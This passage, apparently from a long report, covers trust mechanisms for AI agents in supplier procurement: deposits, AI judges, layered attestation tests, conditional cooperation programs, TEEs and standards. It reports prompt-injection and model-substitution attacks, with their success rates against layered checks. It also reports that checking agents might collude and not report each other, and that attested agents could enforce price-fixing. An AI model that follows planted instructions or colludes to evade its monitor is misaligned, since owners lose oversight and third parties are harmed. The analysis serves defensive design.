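The mechanisms can also fail together. A stolen chip-signing key undermines both the zero-knowledge proofs that rely on attestation and the ratings recorded for attested software.

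### How large a deposit must be

Let g be the supplier's extra gain from cheating, S its stake (the deposit it would forfeit) and p the chance that someone proves the cheating. On average the supplier gains g − pS by cheating, so honesty pays better when

pS > g

If the gain g is $1,000 and p is 0.05, the deposit must exceed $1,000/0.05 = $20,000. If better evidence, such as signed logs, raised p to 0.5, a deposit of just over $2,000 would be enough.

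A good reputation also reduces the deposit needed, because a supplier caught cheating loses future orders too. If those orders are worth V, the condition becomes p(S + V) > g. The supplier in the earlier example earned $10,000 an order, had a discount factor of about 0.88 and could gain an extra $40,000 by selling the drawings. Its future orders are therefore worth about $75,000 today. With a 10% chance of discovery, it would need a deposit of about $325,000, compared with $400,000 if it had no reputation to lose.

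Mistaken verdicts increase the deposit needed to deter cheating. If an honest supplier has a chance q of losing its deposit by mistake, cheating raises its risk only from q to p, and the condition becomes (p − q)S > g. With q at 1%, the $20,000 deposit rises to $25,000, and an honest supplier loses $250 per order on average.

A supplier must also not back many orders with the same deposit. Suppose it cheats 50 customers of $1,000 each, and each has an independent 5% chance of proving it. There is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed, but the supplier then loses only its $20,000 deposit after gaining $50,000. Each order therefore needs its own share of the deposit.

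The condition also assumes that the supplier wants to make money. Hu and Rong point out that a deposit does little against an attacker who is willing to lose it to cause damage.

### Who decides that the supplier cheated

Software can settle a dispute when it can check for the breach, such as a missed deadline or two contradictory signed statements. A leak is much harder to judge. If a rival releases a pump with a similar housing, it may have bought leaked drawings or taken apart a pump from a shop.

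*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that an independent AI overseer decide whether an agent acted maliciously or negligently. If so, the agent's deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. But the overseer would have to read evidence written by the two sides, so either side could try to manipulate it with hidden instructions.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties choose a judge when they sign a contract. They might name a particular model with a particular prompt and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. In one example, a travel agency's agent may book only hotels that such a model rates at least 7 out of 10. The system records the first rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. This makes the judge predictable, but a hotel could still write its description to get a high rating. Ciliberto and colleagues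 suggest testing the judge on borderline and deliberately misleading cases before signing.

The buyer may cheat as well. If it receives the whole $20,000 whenever a supplier is found at fault, it has a reason to invent a leak. Hu and Rong recommend defining faults in advance so that anyone can reproduce the finding, and warn that judges may collude with one side. They add that punishing only malice lets careless suppliers avoid paying for the harm they cause, while punishing accidents too may deter honest suppliers from taking part.

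Escrow prevents some disputes. A third party, or attested software, holds the buyer's payment and releases it when the supplier proves that it has finished the work. This stops the buyer from withholding money it owes and the supplier from collecting early. For the pump housings, the proof could be an independent laboratory's signed measurements.

### Three purchases of increasing value

Hu and Rong argue for requiring proofs and stakes before high-impact actions. They propose four tiers of actions, from reading public information to making life-critical decisions, each requiring different evidence. The platform, not the agent's model, would block an action until it had received the evidence for its tier.

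A manufacturer could apply the same idea to three purchases.

| Purchase | Evidence to demand | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard brackets for $1,000 | A certificate for the firm, a signed quote, and reports from known customers if there are any | The price, if the buyer pays in advance, and some delay |
| Housings for $60,000, for a pump already on sale | Also an attested agent that can send drawings only to approved servers, a tolerance proof on a laboratory's readings, escrow, and a $20,000 deposit | Delay, and any replacement costs above the deposit |
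| Housings for a new pump whose design is worth $2 million | Also an independently run data centre, an audit of the factory, approval by a person, and a contract enforceable in court | Up to $2 million if the design leaks and the buyer can't prove who leaked it |

Like reputation, a deposit protects the buyer better against late or faulty parts than against leaks. The weaker protection against leaks matters less for the $60,000 purchase, because the pump is already on sale and a rival can measure it.

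If a rival would pay $500,000 for the new design and the chance of proving a leak is 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $5 million, more than a typical machine shop could provide. The buyer therefore has to disclose less, for example by making the most revealing part itself.

A supplier might try to avoid the highest tier by requesting one view of the housing at a time, so the buyer's software should add up everything it has already sent. Hu and Rong also recommend a probationary period after a major update, so a supplier that installs a new model would have to provide stronger evidence for a while.

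Hu and Rong accept the objection that requiring proofs and stakes is costly, and recommend proofs only for steps that could do serious harm. Gong argues more broadly that such infrastructure is worthwhile only if it lowers the combined cost of coordination, verification and accountability.

Deposits can also exclude small firms. Setting aside $20,000 for three months costs $400 at 8% interest, and a small workshop may be unable to borrow the money. Hu and Rong propose deposits that start small and grow as an agent gains privileges, but this is safe only if a newcomer's first orders offer little to steal. An insurer could provide the deposit for a fee, but unless it could recover the money from the supplier, the supplier would have less to lose by cheating.

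### What layered checks stopped in tests

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much protection each layer of checks adds. They simulated eight universities, each with five agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid, and used two of the universities for the attack tests. They tried 14 attacks, each in five wordings, on five language models, and ran every combination three times. A panel of five models then judged whether each attack had been stopped.

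| Layers active | What the new layer checks | Average share of attacks stopped | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the model may still refuse | 43% | |
| Identity | The sender signed the request with its key | 49% | Anonymous outsider: from 20% to 100% |
| + Trust | A recognised organisation issued the sender's certificate | 61% | Compromised partner: from 37% to 93% |
| + Attestation | The model, tools and system prompt match approved versions | 76% | Secretly replaced model: from 0% to 100% |
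| + Policy | Each database call follows fixed rules | 84% | Repeated transaction: from 15% to 75% |

Attestation added the most protection. Without it, the other checks never detected that the model had been replaced, because the substitute did the assigned work. A fifth layer records actions in a signed log but blocks nothing. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request and did not noticeably disrupt normal work. Agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with them and 91% without.

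Even with every layer active, 68% of attempts to combine private data from two offices succeeded, as did 48% of attempts to plant hidden instructions and 33% of attempts to make an agent steal data from another office. Nguyen and Husain call the first kind of attack collusion. They could not block it without also blocking honest requests that need both offices, so the log flags such requests for review.

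The 84% average gives every attack equal weight, so it overstates the protection against a determined attacker, who would choose an attack that usually works. The result also depends on the model, since two of the five never stopped the hidden instructions and another stopped them 93% of the time.

Nguyen and Husain ran only some of the stages for three of the attacks and inferred the results of the others from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks they measured at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. They treat changes of 10 to 25 points as noise when no layer targets the attack. Four of the five judging models were also among the models they tested.

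A more important limitation is that the test of attestation used no signed reports. All the organisations ran inside one program, which compared the model, tools and prompt directly with approved values. The results therefore show what accurate attestation would catch, but not whether a hostile machine could fake it. The simulation also checked the agent that received a request, whereas the pump buyer needs to check the other firm's agent. Nguyen and Husain's separate software package does check the caller, but it relies on a report from the caller's own machine.

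The experiments did not include reputation or deposits, so they can't show how much either would add.

### Programs that cooperate only with each other

Verified code lets an agent check another agent and also make its own conduct depend on the other's. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how this can make cooperation rational even when the agents interact only once.

Suppose the buyer and the supplier exchange secrets once. Each gets 2 if both protect them and 0 if both misuse them. If only one misuses them, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Misuse then pays better whatever the other firm does, so both misuse the secrets and get 0. Now let each firm choose a program that can read the other's, and suppose both choose this one:

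*If the other program is identical to this one, protect the secret. Otherwise, misuse it.*

Both programs protect the secrets, and each firm gets 2. A firm that switches to any other program triggers misuse and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff.

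Tennenholtz assumed one computer that could read both programs. Mutual attestation can replace that computer when two firms use separate machines, because each agent can check that the other's measurement equals its own. If the measurements differ, the program would in practice refuse to exchange secrets rather than misuse them.

Requiring identical programs is fragile, because one extra comma would end cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that cooperate if they can find a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with them. When such a program meets its own copy, each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. This condition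 holds for the statement "both programs cooperate", because a proof of it would make them cooperate. If the programs can search for long enough proofs, both find one and cooperate.

Because nobody can prove such things about a language model, a practical commitment has to be built into the code around it. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, an agent must attach to every tool call a proof that the call keeps to the agreed terms. An attested program called the Airlock carries out the call only if the proof is valid. A family could thus stop a travel agent from spending more than €2,000, including fees, even if the agent were malicious. Ciliberto and colleagues proved this guarantee mathematically, but have not measured how often agents can find the necessary proofs in time.

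The attestation must also cover everything that can change whether an agent behaves as promised. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, conditional programs achieve nothing beyond what the ordinary game allows. For example, if the supplier's agent takes its instructions from a prompt that the attestation doesn't measure, two matching measurements give the buyer no reason to expect cooperation.

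### Inspecting a secret without keeping it

A program that provably deletes what it has read can address an old problem in selling ideas. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but may no longer need to pay after seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send agents into a TEE. The name combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) with AI.

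1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The inventor's agent reveals the invention inside the TEE, and the agents negotiate.
3. If both accept a price, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the TEE deletes the invention and the whole conversation.

Suppose the invention is worth $100,000 with the investor's help and $40,000 without it. In the model, the two sides split the extra $60,000 equally, so the price is $70,000. Without the TEE, the inventor would reveal nothing and keep $40,000. Agents may misjudge the price, but the budget limits overpayment, and the inventor's agent can reject a low offer.

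A zero-knowledge proof would be less useful here, because the investor has to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who wants a forklift and gets proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little petrol, when the "machine" is actually an elephant.

The pump manufacturer could use the method to get quotes. Three suppliers' agents could study the full drawings inside TEEs and return only a price. The TEEs would then release the drawings to the winner and delete the other two suppliers' copies. This reduces the number of firms that could leak the design from three to one, but does not stop the winner's staff from leaking it.

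The TEE may also fail. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers' TEEs, so that k providers would have to collude to recover it. If each break-in has a chance p of being detected, and every colluder pays a penalty C if any break-in is detected, collusion does not pay for a secret worth up to

kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 20% and C at $1 million, the limit is $250,000 for one provider and about $2.9 million for three. But owners who tamper with their own servers may leave no trace, in which case p and the limit are both close to zero.

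Agents must also recognise when it is safe to disclose information. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to describe an invention to a buyer, and scored how much each revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told there was no trusted execution environment (TEE) and 0.45 when they were merely told there was one. It rose only to 0.47 when attestation succeeded, but fell to 0.09 when attestation failed.

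All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but three also revealed less after a successful one. The attestations were simulated, and newer models may respond better. Even so, an unsupported claim had a much larger effect than a successful check. Ordinary software should therefore verify the attestation and control what the model can send.

### Collusion that the agents can guarantee

The same methods can help agents cooperate against other people. Suppose two suppliers could sell the housings for $60,000 but agree to quote $75,000. Each is tempted to win the order by quoting $74,000, which makes price-fixing agreements unstable. If each supplier's agent attests that it will hold the higher price as long as the other runs the same program, neither can secretly undercut the other.

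*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) examines a similar threat to deposits. A client gives the same calculation to two cloud companies and compares their answers, and deposits make it unprofitable for the companies to agree on a false answer. This protection fails if the companies can sign a secret contract that enforces their promise to collude. The paper proposes another contract that rewards a company for reporting the collusion.

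Agents may also collude against their own owners. If a firm uses one agent to check another's work, both might better achieve their own goals by not reporting each other. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight simple programs, varying how much each could learn about its opponent on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). When the programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, no collusion was stable at 0.47, but every simulated population ended up colluding at 0.48.

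Language models are much more complicated, so these thresholds do not apply to them. But the experiment suggests that a firm should limit what its agents can learn about the agents that supervise them, even though it wants to know as much as possible about a supplier's agent.

Colluding agents could also corrupt the evidence others rely on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they could shape reputation records and tool directories, which newcomers would then treat as normal.

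Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should need approval or disclosure before agents can use an Airlock to enforce them. Confidential negotiations would make such rules hard to police. A TEE that deletes the drawings after a failed deal can also delete the discussion in which two suppliers fixed their prices. A competition authority could require the TEE to keep an encrypted copy, but honest firms would then have to trust whoever held the key.

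## Standards, costs and incentives to adopt

Two agents can use these mechanisms only if both firms' software supports the same formats. As of late 2026, firms have several ways to exchange evidence of an agent's identity, but formats for evidence about its software, or about whether it followed a rule, are mostly new or still in draft.

### What the standards carry

A shared format can carry evidence of an agent's identity, its authority to act for someone, the state of its software, or its compliance with a rule.

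Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign an agent card. As Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, the signer first rewrites the card in a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that any two programs calculate the same hash from the same card. Checking the signature exposes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address. But according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, operators can choose whether to sign cards, and clients should verify a signature if there is one. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by also deleting the signature, unless the buyer's software requires one from a firm it recognises.

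The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's name to a web domain, a certificate and an entry in a public log. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* stresses that applications still have to decide what an agent may do. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) adds credentials that show who delegated a task to an agent and within what limits, so the supplier could check that the buyer's agent is authorised to spend $60,000. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of adoption, the lowest of which works with firms' existing login systems.

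An agent may also need a credential halfway through a task. *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Shcherbakov, 2026) presents an experimental A2A extension for this. For example, a supplier's agent could pause an order, ask for a signed approval from a manager at the buyer's firm, and resume once it had checked the approval.

AMD, Intel and Microsoft helped to develop TRACE, a format for hardware-attested records of what an agent's software did. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many firms use it.

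The other project, cMCP, produces TRACE records for agents that use MCP. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes how an agent sends its tool calls through a gateway inside a TEE, which allows, blocks or edits each call according to a written policy. The attestation includes the policy's hash. A buyer could later check which tools the supplier's agent called and under which policy, but not what the tools then did with the drawings, because the evidence stops at the gateway.

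Individuals and companies have also submitted drafts to the IETF. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) specifies a signed record of each decision to allow or refuse an action, and *Compliance Receipts Profile* (2026) requires such records to carry a timestamp. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol* combines identity with a score for past behaviour, as AGTP does.

Governments and international bodies have concentrated on identity. China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents, which has seven parts and includes a single system for managing their identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has set up a focus group that treats identity and trustworthiness as separate questions. Its first meeting is planned for November 2026, according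 to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*. In the United States, Otsuka and colleagues report that by April the standards agency NIST had published a concept paper without implementation guidance, and its AI centre, CAISI, had started an initiative on agent standards.

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| A2A signed cards | Released; signing is optional | The signer's identity and an unaltered description |
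| ANS | Draft, with working software | Identity |
| KYA-OS | In development | Identity and authority |
| A2A credential extension | Experimental | Authority, and statements by third parties |
| TRACE and cMCP | Specification published; cMCP is a preview | Software state and compliance with a policy |
| IETF receipt drafts | Drafts | Compliance evidence |
| China's standard | Announced | Identity |
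| ITU and US work | Early planning | Nothing yet |

### No standard field for proofs

Neither MCP nor A2A yet has a standard field for attestation reports, or for proofs like the one Gopalakrishna added to both. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July release, lists stricter authorisation and better tracing of requests but no field for proofs.

The release does let each side list the optional extensions it supports, and A2A has a similar mechanism. Gopalakrishna's field could become such an extension. The open-source project Vaara has implemented another proposal for MCP, called a "tool-call attestation", although this is an ordinary signed statement and needs no TEE. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* describes a new procedure for making experimental extensions official. The two that became official in July cover interactive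 screens and long-running tasks.

Until a proof extension becomes official, firms have to agree on a format privately. If 20 manufacturers and 20 suppliers did this pair by pair, they could need 400 agreements. With a common format, each firm would adapt its software once.

The closest thing to a shared field is the optional "Trust Manifest" in Agent-Card's *AI Catalog*, a draft for listing agents and tools. It can hold statements about an agent's compliance. Segal and Soria Parra, in *Common AI Card and Registry Standard*, plan for the committees that run MCP and A2A to vote on adopting a common card once the specification is finished. A public listing suits a factory's annual audit certificate but not a tolerance proof, which has to include the buyer's nonce and the batch number. The protocols would therefore still need somewhere to put a proof made for a single request.

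### Rules, lists and liability

The two firms can write the pump's tolerance into the order, but a rule about how agents handle customers' drawings needs wider agreement. Otherwise the supplier would have to set up and prove compliance with a slightly different rule for every customer. A trade association could write a shared rule, but its largest members might choose one that their own software already meets.

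Someone also has to approve the measurement of every new software version. Siddique suggests a system like the one for web certificates, with an open format and commercial authorities that vouch for what the evidence contains. He concedes that this would concentrate power in those authorities, and that the largest user of an open format tends to shape it. The authorities might also be lenient if they were paid by the suppliers they approved.

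No jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents in April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies risks but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate. The pump buyer could still sue the supplier for breach of confidentiality under their ordinary contract. Liability is harder to assign if a leak happens even though every proof was valid. The approved filter might pass a message it should have blocked, even though the supplier ran exactly the software that an auditor had approved and the auditor correctly applied the association's rule.

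If a valid proof freed the supplier from liability, the supplier would have little reason to report a weakness it had noticed in the approved filter. But it would have less reason to pay for a proof that had no effect on its liability. A contract could instead presume that a supplier with valid proofs was careful, unless the buyer showed that the supplier knew of the fault.

The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol, whose backers include Google and IBM, would let agents find and verify such terms and the dispute procedure before they make a deal. The firms using the agents would still have to decide which terms to accept.

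They also need to decide what happens when a check fails. Refusing the action, as Gopalakrishna's gateway does, also blocks honest agents whose latest update isn't on the list yet. If this happens on 1 connection in 100, and the check catches an attack on 1 in 10,000, about 99% of failures are false alarms, and staff may start overriding the check. It would be safer to continue the conversation but withhold the drawings until the supplier passes the check.

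### When silence looks bad

Suppliers might adopt proofs even if no law or standard requires them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if sellers can prove their quality for free, buyers will treat silence as a bad sign, so nearly every seller will disclose, an effect known as unravelling.

Suppose careful handling of drawings is worth between $0 and $10,000 an order to buyers, depending on the supplier, with every value equally likely. Each supplier knows the value of its own handling. If none proves it, buyers will pay the average, $5,000. Suppliers whose handling is worth more than that gain by proving it. Buyers will then pay the remaining suppliers only $2,500, the new average, so those whose handling is worth more than $2,500 prove it too. This continues until only the worst supplier has nothing to gain from proof.

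A cost stops the process early. If a proof costs c per order, a supplier worth v discloses when v − c is more than buyers pay a silent one. The supplier at the cut-off, v\*, is indifferent, and silent suppliers are worth v\*/2 on average, so

v\* − c = v\*/2, which gives v\* = 2c

At $1,000 an order, suppliers worth less than $2,000 stay silent. At $5,000, nobody discloses, and buyers learn nothing.

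Small firms are more likely to face a high cost per order. The modest price of an enclave suggests that computing is a minor part of the cost. Engineers and auditors cost much more, and what they charge depends little on the number of orders. If they cost $40,000 a year, a supplier with 400 orders a year pays $100 per order, while one with eight pays $5,000.

Buyers then can't tell a good small firm from a bad large one when neither provides a proof. Suppose half of all suppliers are small firms that can't afford proofs, and the rest are large firms that can provide them at almost no cost. The price for suppliers without proofs settles at about $4,140. Large suppliers worth less than that withhold proofs and are paid the same as the small ones, while a careful small workshop worth $9,000 gets less than half its value. If buyers' software instead rejects every agent without a proof, the workshop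 gets no orders.

Small firms could share the expense. If 50 workshops ran the same approved agent through one hosting company, the $40,000 would come to $800 a year each, or $100 an order. However, a fault in that agent would affect all 50 workshops.

Confidentiality is another reason to stay silent. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this problem, but competition can still push suppliers to reveal more. If one supplier proves that its parts stay within 8 micrometres instead of 12, buyers may suspect that suppliers without the same proof can't meet that limit. Once suppliers compete to prove ever tighter limits, buyers learn roughly the number that the proofs were meant to hide.

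The largest obstacle may be low demand, because a supplier earns nothing extra for a proof if the buyer doesn't check it. If buyers who check pay $5,000 more per order but only 1 buyer in 50 checks, a proof adds an average of $100 per order. Buyers have little reason to install checking software while few suppliers offer proofs. Many organisations also feel safe already. Gopalakrishna cites a survey of 919 security executives and practitioners in which 82% were confident that their existing policies prevented unauthorised actions, even though 88% of organisations reported a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an agent in the past year.

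*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replays. Sharif argues that leaving such measures to individual developers won't work, since encrypted web connections became nearly universal only when browsers and cloud companies enforced them and certificate authorities issued free certificates. By the same reasoning, a large procurement platform that required proofs could create more demand than many separate buyers.

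The law can also create demand for zero-knowledge proofs. Gopalakrishna argues that they help firms meet the EU's data protection rules, which require firms to process no more personal data than a purpose needs. Because these rules cover only personal data, they give firms a reason to hide the size of an individual client's order, but not the dimensions of a pump housing.

Public money can pay for tools that benefit everyone but that no single firm would fund. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million to help agents coordinate securely and verify one another's claims, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million for open-source tools and fundamental research, including three research centres. CCTI announced its £2.4 million grant on 9 November. It plans to tie data to their sources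 and build proofs on top, which addresses the problem that a proof can be valid even when the number it relies on is false. Open-source tools could also reduce the engineering costs that keep small suppliers out, but not the cost of audits.

### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Firms may also hesitate to invest because they will have to replace much of the cryptography. Post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics from most of today's signatures and key exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic said in their statement of 5 December 2026 that the weaknesses they had found do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but are aiming instead for the first half of 2027.

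The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether it affects any part of the pump purchase. But it is clear which parts a move to the new standards would replace.

| Part | Would it need replacing? |
|---|---|
| Signatures on agent cards, receipts and blockchain ratings | Yes; most use elliptic curves |
| Certificates, including the authorities' root keys | Yes |
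| The key exchange in TLS | Yes, if it relies only on the g^(xy) method |
| Signatures on attestation reports | Yes, and this may need new hardware |
| Bulletproofs and other proofs based on discrete logarithms | Yes, but NIST's standards include no substitute |
| Measurements and hash commitments | No, with a suitable hash function |
| FlashProve, Sable and zk-STARKs | No, because they rely on hash functions |

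The new US rules for national security systems still allow the hash functions SHA-384 and SHA-512, as UA.News' *National Security Agency outlines six steps for transition to post-quantum cryptography* reports. A model provider that uses hash-based proofs and signs its commitment to the weights would keep its proof system during the migration but need a new signature scheme.

Attestation may be the slowest part to move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports an NSA warning that hardware roots of trust, the keys and checks built into a device, may be impossible to update after purchase. A supplier that buys a server now might have to replace the whole machine for its attestations to remain acceptable.

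From January, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, and the deadline for the whole federal government has moved from 2035 to 2030. These rules don't apply to the pump manufacturer, but they give chip makers a reason to build the hardware it will need.

The key exchange is the most urgent part for the buyer to upgrade. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An eavesdropper who records the drawings today could read them in a few years, when the design may still be valuable, and no later upgrade would prevent this. Most signatures can wait a little longer, because an attacker must forge one before the buyer relies on it. Old signed records are an exception, since a supplier could disown a genuine quote by claiming it was forged. Placing the quote's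 hash in a public log now would show that the quote existed before such forgeries were possible.

The post-quantum replacements may not stay secure either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. In November the company became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of lattice mathematics, which underlies two adopted standards, although it found no practical way to break them. One precaution is to sign everything with both an old algorithm and a new one, so that a forger has to break both. The OpenA2A draft does this with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature, and ML-DSA-65, a lattice one. The ML-DSA-65 signature adds 3,309 bytes to the 64 bytes of the Ed25519 signature, but the extra size hardly matters for a purchase order.

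Double signing protects the buyer only if the buyer's software requires both signatures. If the software accepts the old signature alone so that suppliers who haven't upgraded can keep trading, it allows a downgrade attack.
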